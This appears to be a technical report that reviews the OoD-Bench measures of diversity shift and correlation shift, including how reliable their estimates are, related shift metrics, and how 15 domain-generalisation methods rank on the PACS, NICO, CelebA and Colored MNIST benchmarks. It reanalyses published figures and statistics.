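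Most photographs have reliable labels, so they are closer to this case than to Colored MNIST. Two of the datasets in OoD-Bench allow a rough check of the estimates, because Ye and colleagues built the splits and published the counts. In their version of NICO, animals make up 3.7% of the pictures taken on snow in the training set and 90% of those in the test set, with similar reversals for the other three backgrounds. If background is the only non-core feature, the exact correlation shift is 0.86, but their estimate is 0.24. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. About 94% of the blond people in the training set are women, compared with half in the test set. The exact value is 0.44 and the estimate is 0.29. The method places both datasets on the correct axis, but 0.24 greatly understates the strength of the spurious correlation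 in NICO.

To check the diversity shift estimate, Ye and colleagues kept the disagreement rate at 10% and made almost every test digit blue. Estimated diversity shift rose to 0.93, while estimated correlation shift stayed at 0.00. Under the formal definition, diversity shift was 0, because they drew the amount of blue from bell curves that give every amount between none and full at least a tiny probability in both environments. The threshold brings the estimate close to 1, which is sensible because no sample would ever contain the overlap.

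### Comparison with single-number distances

In OoD-Bench, Ye and colleagues ran three existing measures of the distance between two distributions on the same variants of Colored MNIST. Earth mover's distance is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if both were piles of soil. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the averages of many functions of the data, and is also used as a training penalty in DomainBed. The Non-i.i.d. Index uses a single formula to measure how far training and test data depart from being independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that all examples come from one distribution.

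| Measure | No shift | Colours fully reversed | Test digits blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth mover's distance | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Non-i.i.d. Index | 0.39 | 1.40 | 10.76 |
| Diversity shift (estimate) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Correlation shift (estimate) | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The first two distances barely change when the colours reverse, even though this reversal ruins a model trained in the standard way. This is probably because each colour remains as common as before, and only its pairing with digits and labels changes. The Non-i.i.d. Index rises steadily with the disagreement rate, but a value of 1.40 could come from reversed colours or from a little blue, so the index alone cannot be used to tell which shift occurred.

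Earth mover's distance rises almost fivefold when the digits turn blue, so Ye and colleagues are harsh to call it insensitive to diversity shift. Their better point is that a single number, however sensitive, cannot separate the two kinds of shift. The comparison also uses only one artificial dataset, in which the two shifts are as clearly distinct as they can be.

### Impossible and unstable estimates

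Both shifts lie between 0 and 1 by definition, but estimates sometimes exceed 1. For Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, Ye and colleagues report a diversity shift of 1.07 ± 0.80 over five runs, an error so large that at least one run must have been far above 1. They also measured PACS with four image networks, training each on five random splits of the data for each of the four held-out domains. All 20 estimates from ResNet-18 were below 1, but 15 of the 60 from three versions of EfficientNet were above 1, and the highest was 2.68.

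Under the formula in step 6, $\hat w$ is exactly the average of $\hat p$ and $\hat q$ if the bumps have the same width in all three densities and the environments are equally large. No term in the diversity sum can then exceed 2, and the estimate cannot exceed 1. Unequal sizes alone would make little difference with 10,000 draws, so different bump widths are the more likely cause of an estimate above 1. In eight dimensions, halving the width of a bump makes it 256 times taller. If $\hat p$ has much narrower bumps than $\hat w$, a few draws near the top of one can dominate the sum. Capping the estimate at 1 would not fix this problem and would make it harder to notice.

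The thresholds cause a different kind of error, because a point counts towards neither shift if the lower of its two densities lies between $10^{-12}$ and $5\times10^{-4}$. Some gap is defensible. The correlation formula divides by $\hat p$ and $\hat q$, so it becomes erratic where either is tiny, and calling every thinly populated region "unseen" would inflate diversity shift. But the upper threshold is high. A standard normal distribution in eight dimensions has a density of only $6.4\times10^{-4}$ at its centre, and about one point in 8,000 drawn from it lies where the density exceeds $5\times10^{-4}$. Trained features usually cluster much more tightly than that, as they evidently do on Colored MNIST. Where they don't, the method can exclude nearly all the points and so report a correlation shift of 0.00.

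The choice of network and the length of training also affect the estimates. On Colored MNIST, the exact correlation value for colour is 0.8 with one of the standard training environments and 0.75 with both. Five estimates using EfficientNet ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 after 500 epochs and averaged 0.45, which is far too low. After 1,000 epochs they ranged from 0.81 to 0.93, and after 4,000 they averaged 0.90. The estimates from longer runs varied less and were closer to the exact value, but were about 0.1 to 0.15 too high.

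Ye and colleagues compared shift estimates from six fully connected networks of different sizes and ResNet-18 on Colored MNIST, and found no significant difference between any two networks, with p-values from 0.66 to 0.99. Those p-values seem to rest on a mistake. The smallest network's correlation estimates average 0.79 and ResNet-18's average 0.64, with little scatter in either group. The published p-value for this pair, 0.66, can be reproduced by pooling each network's five correlation estimates with its five diversity estimates, which are all close to zero. Pooling such different values greatly inflates the scatter. A test on the correlation estimates alone gives a p-value well below 0.01. The difference would fit a small network that keeps colour and drops shape, but EfficientNet's high values do not fit that explanation.

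Ye and colleagues also argue for stability mathematically, using the neural tangent kernel, which describes how very wide networks change during training. As the layers grow without limit, the extracted features follow an equation with a unique solution, so they infer that any sufficiently large network should give similar results. The proof covers fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, and ResNet-18 meets neither condition. The layer that supplies the features also has only eight units, far from the unlimited width the proof assumes. Even where the proof applies, the unique solution could still mix colour with shape.

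Other work with environment classifiers has had similar problems. *ODD* (2025) presents a method for predicting a model's accuracy in a new environment, and uses a small classifier to estimate how much the old and new data overlap. The classifier improved the predictions, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee a good measure of overlap. The result depends on the classifier's training settings and input features, and a reliable measure would need density estimates that are hard to obtain in many dimensions.

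Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, do not divide values into seen and unseen. They point out that the usual definition of concept shift has a gap, because an input that never occurs in one environment could have any label probabilities there. They therefore pair each training input with nearby test inputs by moving one distribution onto the other over the shortest average distance, with a small added term that keeps the pairing spread out. The average distance within pairs, plus that term, measures covariate shift. The average difference between the label distributions of paired inputs measures concept shift. If colour is the only input and the added term is left out, reversing the colours gives a concept shift of 0.8, the same as the correlation shift in OoD-Bench. If every test digit is blue, the concept shift is still 0.4, while the correlation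 shift drops to 0.

Chen and Xia prove that their estimates approach the true values as the sample grows, a guarantee that OoD-Bench lacks. They apply the method to several datasets, including Colored MNIST and PACS. The method depends on a meaningful distance between inputs, and because that distance has no natural maximum, covariate shift is awkward to compare across datasets. The two quantities also differ from those in OoD-Bench, so Chen and Xia's estimates can't simply replace the OoD-Bench ones.

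### Checks for a new dataset

Ye and colleagues have since reworked their code. They warn that the fixed thresholds, which worked for the datasets in the paper, may not work for others. The new code can set the thresholds automatically using i.i.d. data, where both shifts should be close to 0. The estimate for Camelyon17 became 0.96 ± 0.19, which is a possible value, and the one for PACS fell from 0.81 to 0.67. Since the data were the same, the size of that drop gives some idea of how much the estimates depend on the settings.

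This control is also worth running on a new dataset. It involves splitting one environment at random into two halves, treating one as training data and the other as test data, and repeating the whole procedure, including classifier training. Any shift found between the halves is an artefact. The control detects only false positives, so a method that always returned 0 would pass it.

The next check is to vary the random seed, the network and the length of training, and to report every result along with the average. The example command in the new code uses 16 runs for Colored MNIST, which seems better than five. A value above 1 is a failed run and should be reported as one. Counting the sampled points that fall between the thresholds is also useful, because a correlation shift of 0 means little if most points fall there.

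The most informative check is to add a shift of known size. In a two-class dataset, this can be done by stamping a small coloured patch on every image in the control's two random halves. If the patch colour does not match the label in 10% of one half and 50% of the other, the correlation shift should be near 0.4. Giving half the test patches a new colour, regardless of label, should produce a diversity shift of about 0.25. The patch has to go on the dataset's own photographs, with their original labels, because an extractor that also recognises the objects may push the correlation estimate towards 0, and a test on coloured digits with noisy labels would not reveal this.

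## Finding out which shift a benchmark tests

Ye and colleagues ran their estimator on eleven image datasets. The table gives the average of five runs for each, with the standard error where it is not zero. Data with no shift scored 0.00 on both measures.

| Dataset | Contents | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Animals and objects in four styles, 7 classes | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |
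| Office-Home | Everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photos, 65 classes | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Wild animals in front of fixed cameras at four locations, 10 classes | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images from five hospitals, 2 classes | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Objects in six domains, such as sketches and photos | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 |
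| Colored MNIST | Red and green digits, 2 classes | 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | Celebrity faces, blond or not blond | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | Animals and vehicles against four backgrounds | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-A | Photos that fooled an image network | 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
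| ImageNet-V2 | New photos gathered by the original ImageNet procedure | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

The first five datasets mainly have diversity shift, and the next three mainly have correlation shift. The last three use the original ImageNet as the training environment.

Terra Incognita has a higher diversity shift than PACS even though it contains only photographs, probably because each fixed camera always shows the same scenery, so every picture from a new location has a background absent from the training data. Office-Home's diversity shift is low for a dataset with four styles, perhaps because its product pictures look similar to its ordinary photos. Office-Home still belongs to the diversity group because its correlation shift is 0.00.

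ImageNet-R involves the same sort of change as PACS, from photos to paintings and cartoons, but its diversity shift is 0.06, compared with 0.81 for PACS. Nothing obvious about the images explains this difference, so the estimates for the ImageNet variants need more caution than the rest.

### How the CelebA and NICO splits were made

The positions of CelebA and NICO on the map result from how Ye and colleagues selected images. NICO shows each class in nine or ten contexts. Ye and colleagues kept the four that animals and vehicles share (snow, forest, beach and grass) and chose how many pictures to take from each. The first training environment has 400 animals in forest, 400 on grass, 10 on snow and 10 on a beach. For vehicles, these numbers are reversed. The second training environment is slightly less extreme, with 390 and 20 in place of 400 and 10. The test environment reverses the pattern.

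CelebA has more than 200,000 faces, which Ye and colleagues sampled so that gender predicts hair colour in training. Blond men are the smallest group, so their number limits the size of the split. The split uses 1,748 of them, including 362 in the test environment, where all four combinations of hair colour and gender are equally common. The published counts add up to 49,980 images, but the text gives the total as 27,040.

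The counts also show how well the spurious feature alone predicts the label (own arithmetic):

| Environment | NICO, from background | CelebA, from gender |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 97.6% | 96.2% |
| Training 2 | 95.1% | 92.4% |
| Validation | 50% | No separate environment |
| Test | 10% | 50% |

A model that relied entirely on background would do far worse than chance on the NICO test, as would one that relied entirely on color in Colored MNIST. In CelebA, the correlation between gender and the label disappears in the test environment rather than reversing, so a model that relied entirely on gender would perform at chance.

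These scores describe the splits that Ye and colleagues made. Another paper that uses NICO or CelebA with different proportions could test a weaker correlation shift or a mixture of correlation and diversity shift. Readers therefore need the number of images for each combination of class and context to tell which shift a NICO result concerns.

### Counting the datasets in DomainBed

Four of the seven datasets in DomainBed (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet) mainly show diversity shift. Colored MNIST mainly shows correlation shift. VLCS and Rotated MNIST have no estimate.

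Rotated MNIST almost certainly belongs with the four, because each domain rotates the digits by a different angle and the held-out angle is new to the model. VLCS is less certain. Ye and colleagues mention it alongside PACS as a dataset whose domains produce diversity shift, but they did not measure its shift. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022), which presents a method for resisting spurious correlations, notes that the mix of classes within each VLCS domain is less skewed than in datasets built around such correlations, so a strong correlation shift is less likely, though still possible.

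The count is therefore four to one, and probably six to one. *Spawrious* (2023) similarly describes DomainBed as a suite that does not focus on spurious correlations, except in Colored MNIST. So the claim that common benchmarks test mainly one kind of shift holds for DomainBed, the best-known collection of them.

The evidence that these four datasets contain no correlation shift at all is weaker. The two scores cannot add up to more than 1, so Terra Incognita, with a diversity shift of 0.92, can score at most 0.08 for correlation shift, whatever misleading features its pictures contain. The estimator can also miss a background when something else already identifies the environment.

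Benchmarks for correlation shift have a different weakness, which is that the shift is often built in. Colored MNIST is artificial, and the correlations in NICO and CelebA come from deliberate selection. Among the datasets that Ye and colleagues measured, only the ImageNet variants suggest that a large correlation shift can arise unintentionally.

### The surprising score of ImageNet-V2

ImageNet-V2 has a correlation shift of 0.49 relative to ImageNet, close to that of Colored MNIST. Its creators were trying to reproduce ImageNet, and Ye and colleagues call the difference between the two datasets virtually imperceptible. Networks still do worse on ImageNet-V2, and researchers do not fully understand why. Ye and colleagues take the score as a clue that some features correlate differently with the labels in the two datasets.

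A more mundane possible explanation is that ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class. This is an inference, and Ye and colleagues do not discuss it. The method requires estimating how eight features are distributed within each class, and ten examples are far too few for that. Because the formula adds up absolute differences, errors in either direction raise the estimate instead of cancelling out.

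A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there is no shift, and a feature such as "outdoors" applies to half the images in every class. A sample of ten images from a class will often include four or six outdoor scenes instead of five. If the training frequencies are known perfectly, these chance differences alone produce an average correlation shift of 0.12. With four independent features of this kind, ten images spread very unevenly over the sixteen possible combinations, and the false shift rises to 0.52. The real estimator reduces this error by smoothing its densities but increases it by using eight continuous features. A score near 0.49 could therefore come from sampling error, although this calculation doesn't establish that it did.

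ImageNet-V2's estimated correlation shift of about 0.5 may be an artefact of having only ten images per class. Office-Home is a reason to doubt this, because its estimate is 0.00 even though it has only about 60 images per class in each domain, few enough for some false correlation to appear. However, the estimator's density thresholds may hide the error in Office-Home by excluding most of the sampled points. A better test would be to set aside ten images per class from ImageNet itself and compare them with the rest. If that also gave about 0.5, the ImageNet-V2 score would be an artefact.

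As a different check, Ye and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with CORAL and two other methods that had matched or beaten standard training on the diversity datasets. On ImageNet-V2, all three did worse than standard training, as the researchers had expected under correlation shift. But a method that made networks slightly worse at recognising ImageNet classes would have the same effect without any shift, and CORAL's deficit of 0.5 points is no larger than its error bar.

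### Should a benchmark avoid concept shift?

Ye and colleagues recommend testing every method on both diversity-shift and correlation-shift data. *NICO++* seems to recommend the opposite, arguing that a good benchmark combines large covariate shift with small concept shift. Its dataset has about 232,000 photos of 80 categories. Ten contexts, such as water, grass and dim light, apply to all categories, and each category has ten more of its own.

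Its covariate-shift metric looks for the two predictors whose rate of disagreement changes most between the environments:

$$M_{\text{cov}}=\sup_{h_1,h_2}\big|L_{\text{tr}}(h_1,h_2)-L_{\text{te}}(h_1,h_2)\big| .$$

Here $L_{\text{tr}}(h_1,h_2)$ is the share of training inputs on which predictors $h_1$ and $h_2$ disagree, and $L_{\text{te}}(h_1,h_2)$ is the share of test inputs on which they disagree. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ can be any predictors, the metric equals the total variation distance between the two input distributions.

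For concept shift, the metric compares the training environment's labelling rule, $f_{\text{tr}}$, with the test environment's, $f_{\text{te}}$. It computes the share of inputs that the two rules label differently, once on training inputs and once on test inputs, and gives the two results as a minimum and a maximum.

| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, smaller and larger | Diversity shift (Ye and colleagues) | Correlation shift (Ye and colleagues) |
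|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434, 0.537 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.302 | 0.247, 0.612 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| VLCS | 0.256 | 0.303, 0.523 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Office-Home | 0.238 | 0.353, 0.505 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152, 0.192 | Not measured | Not measured |

Covariate shift and diversity shift put PACS, DomainNet and Office-Home in the same order, but correlation shift and concept shift don't agree at all. PACS has a correlation shift of zero and a concept shift of about a half. That second value can't be taken literally, because it would mean that the correct label for half the pictures depends on the domain, and a giraffe has the same correct label in a sketch as in a photo.

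The likely cause is that *NICO++* estimates the labelling rules from the predictions of two models, one trained on each side. A model trained on photos makes many mistakes on sketches because they look unfamiliar, and the metric counts those mistakes as concept shift. A high value on a dataset like PACS is therefore mostly further evidence of diversity shift.

The argument for low concept shift rests on a lower limit for the test error of any predictor $h$:

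$$\varepsilon_{\text{te}}(h)\;\ge\;M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max}-M_{\text{cov}}-\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}(h),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ is the training error and $M_{\text{cpt}}^{\max}$ the larger concept-shift value. If the same circle has label A in training and label B in the test, no method can know this without information about the test environment. A benchmark with many such cases limits every model that fits its training data, however clever the method, and so it cannot separate good methods from bad ones. *NICO++* adds that contradictory labels make results less stable. With standard training, accuracy varied between random seeds by 0.10 points on NICO++ and 0.82 points on PACS.

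The published estimates seem inconsistent with the limit, though. For PACS, they imply that a model with no training error could not exceed 78.8% accuracy, but standard training averaged 85.7% in DomainBed. Both figures can be right only if the DomainBed models mislabelled about 7% of the pictures from the training domains. It seems more likely that the estimated concept shift is too high or the estimated covariate shift is too low.

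The argument for testing both kinds of shift is that real data may contain both, and a benchmark without misleading features cannot show whether a method resists them. A benchmark can include some kinds of correlation shift and still satisfy the *NICO++* principle, because correlation shift need not involve concept shift. In the NICO split of Ye and colleagues, for example, an animal on snow is still an animal. *NICO++* itself has one setting in which a context may be associated with one class in training and another in the test.

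The two recommendations conflict on Colored MNIST. Because some labels are randomly flipped, the most accurate rules for training and test both follow colour, but in opposite directions. They disagree on every image, so concept shift is at its maximum and *NICO++* would reject the dataset. But the shape rule still works equally well in training and test. The limit allows this because it includes the training error, which is higher for shape than for colour. Colored MNIST tests whether a method will learn the shape rule despite that higher error. Low concept shift is a sensible requirement when labels really are contradictory, but it is a poor reason to leave out spurious features.

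*Ego4OOD* (Vaseqi and Clark, 2026) applies the *NICO++* principle to video from wearable cameras. It cites Argo1M as a flawed benchmark because one clip of someone tearing a sachet is labelled "tear" and another "open", a problem that a more robust model would not solve. Ego4OOD groups 203 kinds of action into nine clearer categories, such as gardening and food preparation, and has 20,096 clips from eight locations. The same methods reach 55.7% on Ego4OOD, where chance is 13.5%, and at most 24.9% on Argo1M, where chance is 11.6%.

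Clearer categories don't remove correlations between activities and surroundings, and the accompanying metric cannot detect them because it doesn't use labels. It groups the clips' features into clusters and represents each location by the average of its clips' cluster centres. A location's score is its mean distance from the other locations plus twice the standard deviation of those distances. India has the highest score, 6.78, and the other seven locations range from 5.25 to 5.90. Most of the variation among those seven scores probably reflects how far each location is from India, because their mean distances are only 1.3 to 1.7 while India's is 6.3. The score is therefore better at identifying one unusual location than at ranking the rest.

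### Tables of data have a different problem

Concept shift, a change in the label given the inputs, seems less avoidable in tabular data than in images, where people usually agree on what a picture shows. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. It found that concept shift was the most common kind, although existing benchmarks implicitly concentrate on covariate shift. Concept shift was the main cause of the drop in performance in about 80% of the 169 pairs of training and test populations where performance fell substantially.

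*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) attributes this pattern to missing variables and hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that affect both the inputs and the label. For example, two people may have the same age, education and occupation but different incomes because they live in places with different wages. If the table does not record local wages, the same inputs have different likely labels in the two places.

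This is concept shift, which mostly falls outside Ye and colleagues' scheme. Learning to ignore spurious features does not recover a variable that nobody recorded. Someone who wants to use a model on tabular data therefore has to check whether a benchmark covers concept shift, even if it includes both diversity and correlation shift.

### Does a benchmark penalise spurious features?

A benchmark can also be judged by how models perform on it, without an environment classifier. On many popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on the shifted test data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models lie close to a rising line when one accuracy is plotted against the other.

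In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that in a benchmark for spurious correlations, better training accuracy should not reliably bring better test accuracy. A model that exploits a spurious feature gains accuracy on familiar data and loses it when the feature's link to the label changes. In Colored MNIST, for example, predicting from colour is more accurate than predicting from shape in training but less accurate on the test. If training and test accuracy reliably rise together, the test probably contains no shift that harms models for using spurious features. They conclude that many benchmarks lack the shifts they are supposed to test, which would explain why standard training so often performs best.

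This check needs only the accuracies of a varied set of models. A falling line, where models with higher in-distribution accuracy have lower out-of-distribution accuracy, is good evidence of a harmful spurious feature. A rising line is weaker evidence that there is none, because the models may all rely on the feature equally and differ only in other ways. Liu and colleagues' results on tabular data fit this argument, because training and test accuracy were closely correlated only when the shift was mainly in the inputs.

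An average can also conceal a harmful correlation. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen and colleagues identified large subsets of test data on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. Chance is a less convincing explanation for subsets this large, though a search for exceptions will always find some by chance. On this evidence, some benchmarks contain harmful correlations that the average score doesn't reveal.

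Even when two benchmarks both clearly test correlation shift, a method's results on one may not predict its results on the other. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one such benchmark often perform poorly on another. It advises choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

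### New tests still cover mainly one kind

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It is not a successor to OoD-Bench, despite its name. Lin and colleagues describe it as a test of robustness under covariate shift. The models are shown photos of everyday scenes and streets and must say whether a given object is present. To find difficult cases, Lin and colleagues used two other models that score how well an image matches a word. An object counts as out-of-distribution if its score is low or a wrong word scores higher, and as a hard case if both scoring models flag it. The ten models tested included the now dated GPT-4o, and most were 20 to 30% less accurate on the hard cases than on ordinary ones.

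The hard cases include objects that look unusual and objects that have little to do with the rest of the scene. An unusual appearance suggests diversity shift. An out-of-place object could instead cause errors in a model that guesses objects from their surroundings, which would be closer to correlation shift. The main results do not separate these groups, so readers cannot tell which shift caused the drop in accuracy. Some drop was also likely because Lin and colleagues chose cases that were difficult for two other models.

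Dimitriadis and colleagues state more explicitly that their tabular study deals only with diversity shift. They compare an additive model, which builds its prediction from smooth curves for single features and pairs of features, with LightGBM, a widely used decision-tree method. They used a search algorithm to choose which regions to remove from the training data, looking for ones that a simple model could not predict without training on them. On the 22 datasets kept for the comparison, $R^2$ (a measure of fit that is at most 1) fell by an average of 0.25 less for the additive model than for LightGBM when the models were tested on the removed region.

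The additive model held up better on 18 of the 22 datasets, but two of them account for about 62% of the total advantage, and the median difference is 0.12 (calculated from the published results). This is fair evidence that smooth models handle gaps in the training data better. It is not evidence about how they handle misleading features or changes in the label given the inputs, which Liu and colleagues found to be the most common problem in tabular data.

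## Comparing methods on both kinds of benchmark

DomainBed's results left open the possibility that some methods beat standard training under one kind of shift but not the other. Ye and colleagues tested this by modifying DomainBed and running the same methods on two groups of datasets, one for each shift.

### The experiment

The diversity group contains PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, and the correlation group contains Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO. Ye and colleagues compared standard training with 15 specialised methods on each dataset.

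Ye and colleagues used ResNet-18, a smaller network than the ResNet-50 in DomainBed. Larger networks tend to be more robust, and the researchers expected a smaller one to widen the gaps between methods. They started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, except for NICO, because its animals and vehicles overlap heavily with the ImageNet classes. Colored MNIST needed only a simple two-layer perceptron.

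As in DomainBed, Ye and colleagues ran every method 20 times on each dataset with randomly drawn settings, and they ran this whole search three times. They report the mean of the best accuracies from the three searches, with a standard error.

The ranking score gives a method +1 on a dataset if its mean accuracy lies above the error bar of standard training, −1 if it lies below and 0 if it lies within. On Office-Home, for example, standard training reached 63.3 ± 0.2%, so the bar runs from 63.1% to 63.5%. MMD scores +1 with 63.8%, SagNet −1 with 62.7% and VREx 0 with 63.5%. A method's total can range from −4 to +4 for the diversity group and from −3 to +3 for the correlation group.

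| Method | What it adds to training | Diversity score | Diversity average | Correlation score | Correlation average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | Hides the features the network relies on most | +2 | 71.1% | −1 | 62.9% |
| MMD | Matches feature distributions between environments | +2 | 69.7% | −1 | 68.5% |
| SagNet | Discourages reliance on image style | +1 | 70.4% | −2 | 62.0% |
| Standard training | Nothing | 0 | 70.5% | 0 | 63.1% |
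| IGA | Aligns the gradients of the environments | 0 | 70.2% | −1 | 62.3% |
| CORAL | Matches feature means and covariances | 0 | 69.5% | −1 | 62.4% |
| IRM | Penalises a best final classifier that differs between environments | −1 | 70.3% | 0 | 73.0% |
| VREx | Penalises unequal errors between environments | −1 | 70.0% | +1 | 71.7% |
| GroupDRO | Gives more weight to environments with larger errors | −1 | 68.9% | +1 | 63.7% |
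| ERDG | Aligns the link between features and labels | −2 | 70.1% | 0 | 62.9% |
| DANN | Removes features that identify the environment | −2 | 69.6% | −3 | 60.0% |
| MTL | Gives the classifier a summary of each environment | −2 | 69.5% | 0 | 62.3% |
| Mixup | Blends examples from different environments | −2 | 69.4% | −1 | 62.5% |
| ANDMask | Keeps only updates on which the environments agree | −2 | 69.2% | −2 | 61.5% |
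| ARM | Learns to adapt to each batch of new inputs | −3 | 69.3% | 0 | 62.8% |
| MLDG | Practises transfer between training environments | −4 | 61.0% | −1 | 61.6% |

The averages in the last column were recalculated for this report because five of the averages printed in the paper do not match the accuracies beside them. The largest mismatch is for MLDG, whose average is printed as 56.6% although its three accuracies average 61.6%.

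RSC, MMD and SagNet beat standard training on the diversity group and fall below it on the correlation group. VREx and GroupDRO do the reverse. No method has a positive score on both groups, which is the basis for the claim that success on one kind of shift does not carry over to the other. Ten of the 15 methods score below zero on the diversity group, and nine score below zero on the correlation group.

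### The sizes behind the signs

MMD appears better suited to diversity shift than to correlation shift by its scores, but the reverse by its average accuracy. Its diversity score of +2 ties for the best, yet its average accuracy on the diversity-shift datasets is lower than that of standard training. It gains 0.2 points on PACS, 0.5 on Office-Home and 0.2 on Camelyon17, but loses 4.3 on Terra Incognita. The score is still positive because it counts gains and losses without regard to their size. On the correlation-shift datasets, MMD scores −1, although its average accuracy is more than five points above that of standard training.

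The averages have their own problem, which is that a single dataset dominates the correlation group:

| Method | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 72.1 ± 1.6 |
| IRM | 60.2 ± 2.4 | 85.4 ± 1.2 | 73.3 ± 2.1 |
| VREx | 56.3 ± 1.9 | 87.3 ± 0.2 | 71.5 ± 2.3 |
| MMD | 50.7 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 0.5 | 68.9 ± 1.2 |
| GroupDRO | 32.5 ± 0.2 | 87.5 ± 1.1 | 71.0 ± 0.4 |
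| RSC | 28.6 ± 1.5 | 85.9 ± 0.2 | 74.3 ± 1.9 |

IRM doubles the accuracy of standard training on Colored MNIST, but it does slightly worse on CelebA, and its 1.2-point lead on NICO is smaller than either method's error bar. Ye and colleagues point this out and conclude that current methods are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

Guessing would score 50% on Colored MNIST, and only IRM and VREx clearly beat it. GroupDRO gets a point for an accuracy of 32.5%, and that point makes it one of the two winners under correlation shift, although a model with that accuracy still follows colour most of the time. MMD's 50.7% also counts as a win, but a network that gave the same answer for every image would score about as well. MMD's network may have done roughly that, since its accuracy barely varies between repeats.

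VREx and GroupDRO have positive total correlation scores only because of Colored MNIST. Without it, no method has a positive score (own arithmetic). The best result on NICO came from RSC, which was also one of the best methods under diversity shift. So the evidence that some methods specifically help against correlation shift comes only from coloured digits, not from the two photograph datasets.

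### Opposed or unrelated?

Across the 15 methods, the correlation between scores on the two kinds of benchmark is about −0.11 (own arithmetic), which is close to zero. If the two shifts called for opposite methods, so that whatever helped with one hurt with the other, the correlation should be strongly negative. With so few methods, the uncertainty is large. A rough 95% interval runs from −0.6 to +0.4, which leaves room for either a moderate trade-off or a moderate tendency for good methods to be good at both.

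The lack of overlap between the winners is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose someone picked three of the 15 methods at random as winners under diversity shift, and independently picked two as winners under correlation shift. The probability that no method was on both lists would be

$$\binom{12}{2}\Big/\binom{15}{2}=\frac{66}{105}\approx 63\%.$$

In the published result, each of the five winners also scores below zero on the other group. Shuffling one column of scores at random would produce this pattern about 13% of the time (own arithmetic). That is less often than it would produce a lack of overlap alone, but the pattern is still far from convincing evidence that the two shifts conflict.

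A more ordinary explanation for some of the pattern may be the kind of data each method's inventors tested it on. According to an earlier version of the paper, RSC and SagNet had been tested on diversity data but not correlation data, GroupDRO on correlation data, and VREx on both. Researchers tend to publish a method when it wins on the benchmarks they use, so later comparisons should find it somewhat better on benchmarks of that kind. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, since MLDG had also been tested on diversity data and came last there.

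Ye and colleagues are more careful than the headline. They say that no method is consistently better than standard training on both kinds of data, and that the ranking score doesn't show whether one method is definitely better than another. They also say it is unclear whether there is any compelling pattern across datasets with the same kind of shift. The table does support the more modest claim that a good score on one group of datasets is a poor guide to the score on the other.

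### What a ranking point is worth

A point is surprisingly easy to win or lose by luck. The rule compares a method's mean with the error bar of standard training and ignores the method's own error. The bar itself comes from only three numbers. If a method were exactly as good as standard training, and results varied between repeats in the usual bell-shaped way, its mean would still fall outside the bar with a probability of

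$$P\left(|t_2|>\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)=1-\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\approx 55\%,$$

where $t_2$ follows Student's $t$ distribution with two degrees of freedom (own arithmetic). Over four datasets, such a method would have about a 37% chance of a positive total and a 16% chance of +2 or better. Fifteen methods that changed nothing would therefore produce five or six "winners" on average. The diversity group has three.

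The problem is worst on PACS, where standard training scored 81.5 ± 0.0%, so any visible difference from that accuracy earns or loses a method a full point. SagNet and CORAL each gain a point with 81.6%, although their own error bars are 0.4 and 0.6. Three results sometimes agree closely by chance, and ANDMask also has an error bar of 0.0, so the zero does not mean that standard training is unusually stable on PACS.

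The most common error bar on PACS among methods other than standard training is 0.4. If standard training had the same error bar, SagNet's diversity score would drop from +1 to 0 and MMD's from +2 to +1, while RSC would keep its +2 (own arithmetic). However, RSC's 43.6% on Terra Incognita is only 0.1 points above the top of standard training's error bar.

The scores also depend on one another, because every method is compared with the same three runs of standard training. If those runs happen to do badly, all 15 methods look better. On Camelyon17, ten methods gain a point, mostly for leads of less than half a percentage point over a baseline of 94.7 ± 0.1%. These methods may help a little with tissue images from a new hospital, but it is equally possible that the baseline came out slightly low.

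CORAL's diversity score has a smaller inconsistency. The table for the correlation group, which repeats every method's diversity score, lists CORAL's as −1, but its results, two above the bar and two below, add up to 0. Using −1 changes the correlation between the two columns only from −0.11 to −0.10.

### Different selection rules for different shifts

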